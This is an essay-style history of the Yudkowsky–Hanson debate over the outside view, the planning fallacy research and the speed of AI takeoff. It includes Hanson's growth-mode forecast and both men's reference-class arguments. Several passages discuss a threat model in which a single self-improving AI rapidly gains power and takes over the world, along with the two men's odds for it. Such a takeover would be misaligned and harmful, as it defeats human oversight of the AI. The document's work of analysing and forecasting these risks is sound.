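# Yudkowsky on the outside view: the planning fallacy and AI takeoff

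## The planning fallacy and the first exchange on AI, 2005 to 2007

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers to predict how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, and to ignore whatever seemed special about their own. In 2008 he objected when the economist Robin Hanson used past jumps in the rate of economic growth to forecast the arrival and speed of advanced AI. On its face, he was treating AI as a special case, which he had told readers not to do with their own projects.

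Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and human reasoning, and a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and runs the blog Overcoming Bias, where both men posted in these years. Much of their disagreement concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky thought a FOOM was likely, meaning a takeoff so fast and local that one AI project overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought it was unlikely. The institute later published their debate as a book.

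The dispute takes its vocabulary from older work in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979, the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner or cost less than similar past projects did. People commit it even when they know their own record. In a classroom survey that Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) report in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected.

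Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to a choice between two ways of forecasting. Someone taking the inside view forecasts from the features and steps of the case at hand, while someone taking the outside view looks up how similar past cases (the reference class) turned out and leaves aside what is special about this one.

### Kahneman's curriculum committee

The standard illustration is a story Kahneman told about his own mistake. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

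Seymour Fox, dean of education at the Hebrew University and an expert in curriculum development, was one of the people writing down a number. Kahneman asked him to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and say how much longer they had needed from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman then asked how their own team compared. Fox said it was below average, "but not by much."

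They carried on anyway. The book took eight years to finish. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

Fox had known all of this when he wrote down an estimate in line with everyone else's. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, a talk that July, Kahneman (2007) said the instructive part was that Fox had not used his knowledge of other teams in his forecast for this one.

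The story is weak evidence. Kahneman admitted in the talk that he had told it so many times that he could not be sure whether he remembered the event or the story, and he called the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke." He argued for the outside view on the general grounds that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside-view forecast is nowhere near it.

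Two of Kahneman's qualifications to the outside view matter for what came later. First, the right reference class can be hard to find. He told his 2007 audience that there are "many difficulties in determining the reference class," though a team writing a curriculum could plainly compare itself with other teams writing curricula. Second, the class average is a starting point, which the forecaster may adjust for the particulars of the case. If you had to guess a woman's height and knew only that she lived in New York City, you would guess the average for women there. If you then learned that her son was the starting center on his high school basketball team, you would guess higher.

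Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had already published the curriculum story in 1993, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a paper on how organizations handle risk. They argued that decision makers "have a strong tendency to consider problems as unique" and so neglect the statistics of the past. This paper brought the outside view into an argument about AI.

### October 2005

The argument took place on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. On October 11, 2005, Hanson (2005) posted a message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, which contained a passage from a book review by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The reviewers quoted Kahneman and Lovallo as saying that, given equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate. Hanson asked whether people on the list were overestimating technical change because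 they pictured the particular process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations had taken.

Yudkowsky replied that night that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. An outside view, he wrote, needs data that are close to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), like repeated rolls of one die, where no roll affects another and past results give the odds for the next. Analogies to past situations do not meet that standard, and in his view people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be.

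In 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed." He was not then claiming that an inside view, based on his own detailed picture of AI, could supply the date that history could not.

Hanson replied that the paper rightly set no such condition about data, since people make useful comparisons with much looser material. He then proposed his own reference class: all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. He argued that counting how often those events came about, and how long they took, would give a usable estimate even with no other information. With more information about each prediction, one could run a regression. Hanson suggested only the method and gave no figures for this class.

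The next day, Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that this was exactly what one cannot do. If the reference class is not immediately obvious, he argued, one can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The curriculum forecast had worked because the class was obvious. Hanson had chosen his class with a fair idea of what the data would show. Yudkowsky asked why he had not used the class of predictions about technology, or of predictions by people whose names, like both of Hanson's, end in "N". There was also no existing list of such predictions to consult. Anyone compiling one would have to decide what counted, and would most easily remember the famous successes or the famous failures, depending on which conclusion they favored.

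According to Yudkowsky, you get a real outside view by opening a statistical paper or asking an expert what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing." He argued that this is quick, takes little effort and leaves few places to go wrong. He considered choosing analogies to support an argument a different activity, even when it is presented in statistical language.

Hanson replied within three hours, mostly with a long quotation from Kahneman and Lovallo. They had written that people will normally treat an important decision as unique, even when they have information that could support an outside view. Using that information feels wrong to them, and ignoring the problem's unique features can look irresponsible, so taking an outside view requires deliberate effort. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's message was an example of what they warned against. He granted that analysts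 may bias a result if they drop cases because of how those cases affect it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement," and he cited the success of simple linear models against expert intuition.

Hanson was right about what the paper says. Kahneman and Lovallo recommend treating a problem as an instance of "a broader category", which is a much weaker requirement than i.i.d. The curriculum teams would have failed the i.i.d. test, since Fox was recalling groups in other subjects from memory. Kahneman mentioned biology and mathematics in the talk. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this, because his second message replaces the i.i.d. requirement with obviousness rather than defending it.

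His other objection holds up better against Hanson's reply. If forecasters pick the reference class after seeing the question, their opinions can influence the choice and therefore the answer, and the later arithmetic does not correct for this. Hanson's linear models do not help much here, because their reputation rests on repeated judgments such as diagnoses and student admissions, where it is clear which earlier cases belong in the data.

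The weakness in Yudkowsky's position was that he declined to say what makes a reference class obvious. He thought any list of criteria would tempt people to argue that their far-fetched class met it, or that their curriculum project did not. He relied on common sense instead, but that leaves no way to settle cases where two people's common sense disagrees, as it already did about the arrival of AI.

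A month later Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, recalled the exchange while commenting on a draft statement about technology policy. Finney (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, wrote that he had seen no consensus on whether the history of disruptive technologies could guide forecasts of new ones. He also remarked that forecasting by scenario, the inside method, was prone to many kinds of bias. Yudkowsky's reply began, "Correct." So he accepted the psychologists' finding about inside views but denied that it gave anyone an outside view of AI.

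Yudkowsky first stated his restriction on reference classes in an argument about AI, against someone who had just suggested that people like him expected too much too soon. This was two years before he published his advice on planning and three years before Hanson's growth forecast, so he did not invent the restriction to avoid accepting that forecast.

### The 2007 post

Yudkowsky's September 2007 essay *Planning Fallacy*, which does not mention AI, opens with three notorious overruns. Denver's international airport opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget, the Eurofighter Typhoon was delivered 54 months late and cost $19 billion instead of $7 billion, and the Sydney Opera House cost $102 million instead of the estimated $7 million. Yudkowsky allows that bureaucracy and bad government incentives very probably contributed to such overruns, but he focuses on the bias that remains when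 one person plans one task.

Yudkowsky draws mainly on Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross for his account of the planning fallacy. In a study they published in 1995, students gave the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure they would finish an academic project. If the students had judged their own uncertainty well, about half would have finished by the first date and nearly all by the last. Yudkowsky reports that 13 percent finished by their 50 percent date, 19 percent by their 75 percent date and 45 percent by their 99 percent date.

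Yudkowsky also cites a finding by Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues that people's "best guess" forecasts were indistinguishable from their "best case" forecasts. He writes that reality usually turns out somewhat worse than the "worst case."

The 1994 paper by Buehler and colleagues gives a more mixed picture of the same bias. They telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. Those who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Their average forecast if everything went as well as possible was 27.4 days, so here the best guess was about six days longer than the best case. Their average forecast if everything went as badly as possible was 48.6 days, which was also too short, though not by a statistically significant margin. Students who predicted a later date did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between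 prediction and result, so an inside view can distinguish slow projects from quick ones even when it is badly off on average.

Yudkowsky recommends the outside view as a remedy for the bias and cites two more studies in support. In one, Buehler and colleagues asked a group of people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. This group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who simply gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the second group's forecast was off by only about a day. Detailed planning made people more optimistic but not faster. Nobody in either group was forecasting from past Christmases, so the experiment is evidence against detailed inside views but does not test the outside view.

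The other study is more relevant to correcting the fallacy. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before the deadline. A forecast based on that memory would have been exactly right. Yudkowsky comments, "This is the power of the outside view over the inside view."

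### Whether recalling the past helps

The researchers only compared the Japanese students' record with the outcome; the students did not use the record to make their forecasts. Buehler and colleagues had already tried to get people to use what they remembered, in the fourth study of their 1994 paper. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer secretly recorded when each student finished. One group just predicted a finishing time. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

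| What students did before predicting | Days predicted | Days taken | Average miss in either direction (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Recalling past experience alone did almost nothing to reduce the students' optimism, even though they had just reported that they usually finish about a day before a deadline and had been told to keep this in mind. Applying past experience to the current task removed the optimism but did not make individual forecasts more accurate. The third group's predictions were off by as much as the other groups', but some were too early and others too late.

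The record was also a poor guide in this case. Across the groups, students remembered finishing such work an average of 1.3 days before the deadline. A student with two weeks who forecast from that average would have predicted taking 12.7 days, but students with two weeks took 9.1. Buehler and colleagues observe that anyone who had relied on past times alone would have been far too pessimistic, the reverse of the Japanese result. They concluded that "we do not yet have compelling evidence" that people can make their forecasts more accurate by recalling their own past performance. Their general advice was to use both the particulars and the record in most cases, which is closer to Kahneman's advice than to Yudkowsky's.

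Yudkowsky's post also advises asking an experienced outsider. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues had 123 other students predict when people in the no-prompt group would finish. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the work had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers overestimated by slightly more than the people doing the work had underestimated, and they were no more accurate. This is only a partial test of the advice, because the observers were undergraduates with a page of information about a stranger and had nothing like Fox's knowledge of other teams. Buehler and colleagues also did not expect outsiders to be too pessimistic in general. An outsider who relies on a person's record will be too optimistic if the new task runs later than the earlier ones did.

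Later work gives the outside view somewhat more support, provided people are led through it step by step. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a dissertation supervised by Buehler, Friesdorf (2020) first asked 322 students whether they tended to finish later than they predicted. On average they said they did, slightly, but this awareness did not make their next prediction less optimistic. She then took 1,425 participants through a structured procedure: identify comparable past projects, record how they turned out, and place the present project among them. In three of four studies, the procedure made predictions less optimistically biased. It depends on memory, however, because people rarely keep records of their own projects, and psychologists disagree about whether people remember past durations correctly.

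The procedure came from large public works. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes its first practical use, on a transport project. Friesdorf reports that tests on big construction projects have supported it, and that nobody had tried it on personal projects before she did. This history fits poorly with the first of two limits Yudkowsky put on his advice.

Yudkowsky states the first limit just before he introduces the outside view. "It won't work for messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport," he writes, though it will for much personal planning and some small-scale work in organizations. He gives no reason. He may have been right if he meant that a better forecast would not solve the political problems of a giant project. But if he meant that past giant projects cannot help predict the next one, planners were already showing that they can.

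The second limit is the one that bears on AI. Yudkowsky writes that the method is fairly reliable "if you're doing something broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects." This condition is looser than the one he gave Hanson in 2005, which required the earlier cases to be obvious and nearly identical.

Yudkowsky ends by telling the reader to ask how long similar projects took, without considering any of the special properties of this one. He warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and won't account for the special reasons to expect this task to go faster, but he says, "This answer is true. Deal with it." He doesn't include a second step in which the planner adjusts the estimate, so Kahneman's example of the woman with the tall son doesn't apply.

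If the condition takes priority, a forecaster must first look closely at the case in hand to decide whether any broadly similar cases exist, and must ignore its special features only if they do. A reader could instead give priority to the ending, which would make "nothing like this has happened before" one more special reason to ignore, and perhaps the most tempting. Yudkowsky did not say in the post who decides whether a project is similar enough, or how. He and Hanson had to argue about this the following year, when Hanson produced a set of past cases for AI.

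## Hanson's growth forecast and Yudkowsky's limits on the outside view, 2008

In 2005 Hanson proposed a reference class for AI without collecting any cases, but by June 2008 he had some. That month he published a forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and then presented the forecast on Overcoming Bias as an outside view.

Hanson's cases were jumps in the rate of growth. He divided the past into a few growth modes, long periods in which brain size, population or the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate, with short transitions to a much faster rate. He called each transition a "singularity," a word other futurists used mostly for the arrival of machines smarter than people.

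### From doubling times to a forecast

The numbers come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which Hanson had first drafted ten years earlier. He started from a history of world economic output that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from output and population estimates. Hanson replaced the figures for the time before 10,000 B.C. and fitted curves to the result. For the time before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing each mode's doubling time by the next mode's shows how much growth sped up between them. If the coming speed-up resembles a past one, dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by that past speed-up gives the next doubling time.

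| What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | 15 years divided by that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | about 150 times | about 5 weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | about 270 times | about 3 weeks |
| Industry | 15 years | about 57 times | about 3 months |

This gives a world economy that doubles every three weeks to three months. Hanson's published range was "a week to a month." In the IEEE Spectrum article, he put the last two speed-ups at factors of 250 and 60 and the current doubling time at about 15 years, but those figures also give three weeks to three months.

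The difference probably comes from a second way of fitting the curves, which Hanson preferred. The doubling times in the table come from adding the modes together. His preferred formula combines the output of an old mode, x, and a new mode, y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which is ordinary addition when a is 1. A large a makes growth switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an a close to 0 makes the switch very slow. The best fit gave an a of 2.4 for the start of farming and only 0.094 for the start of industry. According to this model, the Industrial Revolution was still going on, and the new economy would not outweigh the old one until 2020. The 15-year doubling time was therefore a blend of old and new, and industry's own doubling time came out at 6.3 years.

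Hanson started from a doubling time of 6.3 years, applied this model's own speed-ups, and calculated that the next mode would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 1.3 and 5.5 weeks, which is close to "a week to a month," so he may have done a similar calculation for the magazine. If so, he mixed two models, because the figure of 60 comes from comparing farming with the 15-year doubling time. With the 6.3-year doubling time, it would be about 144.

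The bigger problem is that the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The additive model needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to match the slow start of industry, so it splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps. If the next jump resembled one of those, the economy would double every year or every four years, not every few weeks. Yet the two models fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 percent for the additive model and 1.7 percent for the one Hanson preferred. He also tested both models using only data up to 1900. The economy grew 37-fold by 2000, while the additive model predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

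Some of the doubling times are also based on very little data. Hanson had two population estimates for the nearly two million years before 10,000 B.C. Nothing in the curves explains why successive speed-ups should be about the same size. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that equal speed-ups would eventually make growth infinite. It suggests that the speed-ups shrink instead, from a factor of 250 to 60 to 15, which would make the next doubling time one year. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later essay on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason to expect the growth modes to follow any pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

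Hanson similarly estimated the date by counting doublings. The economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. By 2008 it had doubled about ten times in the industrial era, so another transition already looked overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. The magazine printed that he "expected" a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson said on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that one "may" come.

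### A fast takeoff without a takeover

Hanson was forecasting rapid change. He wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold.

Hanson expected this growth across the whole economy. No improvement to one industry could cause it, because even manufacturing made up less than 10 percent of the American economy. But wages made up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labor would affect the whole economy. He thought the most likely substitute was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. Owners could copy a trained emulation far faster than anyone can raise and educate a child. The forecast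 did not require machines that were smarter than people or that improved their own intelligence.

In his June 20 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson considered Yudkowsky's worry that an AI in someone's basement could grow powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. He argued that each new growth mode had given those who started it a smaller advantage than the last. People had become better at sharing information, so others could copy a new method instead of losing out to whoever had it. Economies had also come to depend on each other over wider areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson added that fewer generations now pass during each doubling, leaving less time for a lead to build up, though he granted that this would change if generations became shorter. He concluded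 that the next transition would bring moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

One reader replied that farming and industrial methods had been hard to keep secret, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server. This is a good objection to the argument from shared information because it gives a reason for the trend to reverse with AI. Hanson had already warned about reasons of this kind. He wrote that people still prefer inside views after hearing that outside views work better, and justify this by calling the current case exceptional. He told readers to expect "excuses" for exempting the next singularity too.

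### Plato and the candle

Yudkowsky's next post, *The Outside View's Domain*, is a dialogue based on Plato's *Phaedo* and does not mention Hanson or AI. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must survive in Hades. Yudkowsky gives this argument to a character named Plato who has read the research on the planning fallacy. A second character, Phaecrinon, objects that death is not much like sleep. Plato answers that software managers also say their projects are different.

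Plato is following the advice at the end of Yudkowsky's own 2007 post while ignoring its condition, that broadly similar projects must exist.

Phaecrinon then asks why life should be like sleep and not like a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Plato thinks it is self-evident that life belongs with cyclical things such as sleep and the Sun, but Phaecrinon doesn't, and neither can show the other which resemblance matters. Each could accuse the other of ignoring the outside view. Yudkowsky's 2005 objection applies here too, and the rival reference class is at least as plausible as the original one.

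In 2005 he had declined to say what makes a reference class good. Here he says the past cases must have similar internal causes. Teams writing textbooks run into the same sorts of delay, and Christmas shopping changes little from year to year. But someone who always finishes shopping a day before Christmas shouldn't conclude that they will finish a textbook a day before its deadline.

The test is reasonable, but a forecaster has to look inside two processes to find out whether they have similar causes, and so needs the inside view to decide when the outside view applies. Anyone biased toward treating their case as special can bring that bias into the decision. When Plato raises the example of a software manager who says that his project differs from others as a cat differs from a human, Phaecrinon answers that such people "are fools and nothing can be done about it."

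Yudkowsky also gives Plato some good arguments. An outside view can be a poor estimate and still be the best one available. If you have only ever seen humans sleep, their sleeping hours may be your best guess for a cat's. Phaecrinon says that two people who argue about causes can at least have the same argument and eventually test the answer, while two people with rival reference classes are stuck. The dialogue ends with Plato's reply that the people arguing about causes may only be agreeing on something foolish, and that either of the rival outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view.

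### The argument in the comments

Hanson complained in a post that Yudkowsky had written a parable instead of speaking plainly. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wrote it because Hanson's warning about excuses had annoyed him. He had read the warning as a claim that four events Hanson had chosen to call singularities would outweigh any inside reasoning, and as an attack on the motives of anyone who disagreed. Hanson apologized for being unclear and said he had meant only that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and tend to get less.

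Yudkowsky then ranked three methods by reliability. He put precise inside views first, as in aerospace engineering, then outside views with many samples, and then imprecise inside views, which he called weak and confusing. He said that he had nothing like an aerospace engineer's knowledge of advanced AI. This placed his own method last, but he claimed that no outside view with many samples existed for AI. Hanson's series had only three past speed-ups, so it did not qualify. A reader of the dialogue had compared forecasting from it to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners.

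Yudkowsky listed four things, any one of which he thought would prevent anyone from predicting the doubling time after AI from the doubling time of the human economy:

- "fully wraparound" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the very abilities with which it makes its next improvements
- thought at the speed of transistors
- molecular manufacturing, or building things with molecular precision
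- one mind's ability to make another with motives of its choosing

Hanson answered that people had always improved their means of improvement, and that manufacturing had long been slowly gaining precision. He saw both as part of the old system and did not see why more of either would suddenly replace that system. When a reader made a similar point about self-improvement, Yudkowsky replied that the important words were "fully wraparound," and that rewriting your own source code is rather different from reading a blog about overcoming bias.

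Yudkowsky's four reasons weaken Hanson's figure of "a week to a month" more than the forecast of a jump. Minds that think at transistor speed are a reason to expect much faster growth, which Hanson also predicted. The four reasons also don't settle whether one project could keep the gains to itself, which was their main disagreement.

Hanson replied more generally that comparisons become less useful as cases become less alike, but he saw no sharp cutoff where they become useless. He thought Yudkowsky believed in such a cutoff because Yudkowsky had little experience of social science. Hanson wrote that to compare two things usefully, you only need a useful abstraction that covers both, and that many useful abstractions don't describe detailed causes.

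### Three kinds of problem

When Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject that November, Yudkowsky turned his ranking into three categories of problems in a post called *The Weak Inside View*. When people understand each part of a problem precisely, they can use a strong inside view to calculate a result nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. The outside view does better when a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people tend to be optimistic and run into unforeseen trouble. Yudkowsky links this second category to his 2007 post on the planning fallacy and repeats its advice not to adjust the estimate.

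The third kind covers new things whose causes differ from those of anything before them. Yudkowsky says the outside view fails here too, because people argue about which past cases count as similar. The best they can do is a weak inside view, in which they reason about the new process's causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support heavily favors one side. This shows that the condition about similar projects takes priority in his 2007 advice.

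Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, which then happened roughly every eighteen months. He objected to the futurist Ray Kurzweil extending the trend far past the arrival of machines smarter than people. Human engineers produce Moore's Law, and its pace is presumably related to how fast they think. If minds running a million times faster take over the engineering, you can't infer much about the new pace from the old one. Yudkowsky would not have bet against someone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be doing the work.

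For the period after that change, he predicted only that progress "ought to speed up." He gave no rate, and acknowledged that computing might leap to its physical limits and then stop. In the comments he calculated that if the trend stayed unchanged, minds a million times as fast as ours would do ten million years of thinking in ten years, while chips would become only about a hundred times faster.

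A reader answered that chip designers already needed more help from computers with each generation just to keep the doubling time constant, because the remaining problems kept getting harder. This is a real problem for the argument, since it shows that more thinking need not produce faster progress. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if rising difficulty cancelled out a million-fold increase in speed. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know any systematic way to resolve the disagreement, even though the reader had made an argument about causes, the sort he had said two people could make progress on.

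Yudkowsky applied the same test to Hanson's series. He asked why the transitions had happened, why they had resembled each other, and whether the same causes were still operating. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in the nature of real estate.

Hanson could have answered that his series already included a deep change in what caused growth. Evolution enlarged animal brains, while people and what they learned from each other drove most of the growth that followed. Growth sped up by a factor of about 150 at that point, which is between the other two speed-ups. This is slight evidence that the pattern can continue when the cause of growth changes. But it is a single case, and Hanson had written that brain size was not directly comparable with economic output.

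### The odds

Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series did not continue. Hanson gave a 1/4 to 1/2 chance that it would not continue roughly as before. He was much less sure of the pattern than his warning about excuses had suggested.

Hanson was more confident that a sudden AI takeover was unlikely. The same day, he gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a brain, would change suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%." Yudkowsky did not dispute the figure in his reply, and said only that the mathematician I. J. Good, not he, had first suggested an intelligence explosion.

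Hanson's two estimates imply that he had reasons beyond the growth series to doubt a takeover. He gave the series at least a 1/4 chance of failing and a takeover less than a 1 percent chance overall, so he must have put the chance of a takeover below about 4 percent even if the series failed. His other stated reasons were the opinions of most older AI researchers, who thought success was many decades away, and what he had learned from people who study economic growth.

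Hanson also made a smaller-scale comparison, to a team that the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led in the 1960s. The team built computer tools to help it build better tools. It introduced the mouse and gave an early demonstration of hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding and dispersed in the early 1970s without having taken over much. Hanson argued that building powerful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and asked why a small team of AIs should be any different. Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. In his view, the important factor was how quickly a project's output makes the project itself more capable, and Engelbart's tools had not made his team much better at improving tools.

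### Whose abstractions?

Hanson disliked the contrast between "surface" analogies and "inside" views and preferred to talk about choosing abstractions. An abstraction keeps some details and leaves out others, and which ones are worth keeping depends on the question. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar texture and color is superficial if you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but the comparison is deep if you want to hang the hammer on the wall as decoration. Hanson thought the most useful abstractions for the creation of machine minds came from the study of innovation and growth, and in those terms humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

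Yudkowsky objected that all the hammer examples relied on looking directly at the hammer, rather than putting it in a group of past events and predicting that it would behave like the others. He also thought that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion. He wanted to know what causal reasoning had led Hanson to group these together, since that reasoning would itself be a weak inside view.

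Hanson replied that his abstractions were not an arbitrary list of events and that thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades. Yudkowsky, he said, relied on abstractions he had worked out himself, which few others had adopted and nobody had tested on many different cases. This is a serious criticism of Yudkowsky, but it supports the forecast less than Hanson suggested. Economists had tested theories of growth but not the sequence of growth modes, and Hanson had introduced his paper by saying that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modeled history that way before.

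Yudkowsky had already conceded, when he introduced his three kinds of problem, that they were "to some extent an argument produced after the conclusion." The conclusion was his reluctance to make numerical forecasts. When he was younger, he had used Moore's Law to estimate when computers would match the brain, but he then decided that the numbers meant little and gave them up.

Yudkowsky also wondered how weak inside views had done in the past when they conflicted with a trend. He could not think of a single case, though he added, "perhaps I only lack history." The next day he described the first molecule that copied itself, which no trend in the earlier universe could have predicted and which led to all of life. This is an example of a trend failing, but not of a weak inside view succeeding, and Yudkowsky did not say that he would have guessed what was coming if he had been there.

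## The charge of special pleading and the replies, 2009 to 2013

Yudkowsky had told planners to ignore the reasons their projects seemed different, yet his case for a FOOM consisted of reasons why AI is different. Critics on LessWrong, the discussion site where his essays now appeared, accused him of exempting his forecast from his own rule.

Yudkowsky could not answer the charge of special pleading just by pointing to differences between AI and past cases, even if those differences were real. Planners who finish late can also point to real differences between their projects and earlier ones. The outside view exists because people are bad at judging how much such differences matter. Yudkowsky's condition that the projects be similar did not solve this problem as long as the forecaster still decided which projects were similar.

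### A class with no successes

The bluntest critic was taw, a LessWrong writer. According to Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), taw placed the Singularity in the reference class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or ..." gave that class a success rate of zero, and concluded that the Singularity deserved a very low probability. Anyone who disagreed, taw argued, should either find a class in which superhuman AI looked likely or name a kind of situation where outside views fail badly and the data are too poor for exact prediction, but people can somehow predict reliably.

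The challenge is stronger than the reference class it relies on. A run of failures doesn't make a later success impossible. If a hundred such beliefs have failed and you know nothing else, a standard rule for small samples (add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure) gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance. The class also mixes prophets with people reasoning about a technology. Yudkowsky replied that beliefs in a future just like the past also have a success rate of zero. But as one reader noted, the world could change a great deal without a Singularity, so his reply was no argument for one.

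The second half of the challenge was to name cases in which a weak inside view had worked. In 2008 Yudkowsky could not think of one that beat a trend. Now he suggested the computing pioneer Ted Nelson and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler on the rise of the internet, and the physicist Leo Szilard on nuclear détente. A commenter had offered him the opposite kind of case, people who ignored every scare about coal or oil and guessed that the economy would keep growing at 2 or 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky and the commenter were both choosing their cases with hindsight. Yudkowsky soon acknowledged the danger that defenders of inside views, his own side, would "pick one person out of a crowd who happened to get it right."

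### Yudkowsky's own dates

In January 2010 another LessWrong writer picked a reference class much closer to the planning fallacy. The writer argued that building AI is a research project, and that Yudkowsky's own examples included students' academic projects. The writer said readers should look up what AI researchers, including Yudkowsky, had said about their own schedules.

Yudkowsky's own record fits the pattern described in his 2007 post. In January 2001 someone on a mailing list remarked that his date for the Singularity had moved from about 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In a reply titled *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) said his range still went up to 2020 but called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity." His main reason for the earlier date was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers.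 He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand or more. Like the Christmas shoppers who planned where and when to buy, he expected to finish sooner once he had worked out the details.

Some of Yudkowsky's early dates were goals, and others were forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, which he described as the probable deadline for building AI before more destructive technologies arrived, not as the most likely date. In a 2022 review of his record, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel quotes him as expecting his team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010." Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. One reader commented on the post that for people who break new ground "a mixed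 track record is the price of entry." Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills.

Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the January 2010 thread, he said the writer must have been thinking of the Yudkowsky of 1998, who was barely old enough to vote. But the 2008 forecast came later, and Garfinkel found signs that in 2005 Yudkowsky still thought a very small team at his institute could build AI.

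Yudkowsky also objected to being grouped with people who predict AI within ten years, because he said only that it would come at some unknown time. The writer replied that nobody could prove such a prediction wrong, and that the class should cover anyone who expected AI within fifty years. The next month a reader asked what "eventually" meant. Yudkowsky said his probabilities peaked 20 to 40 years ahead and had a long tail. So he did belong in the class, although his forecast was now far less precise than in 2001.

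### Building AI and what it does afterwards

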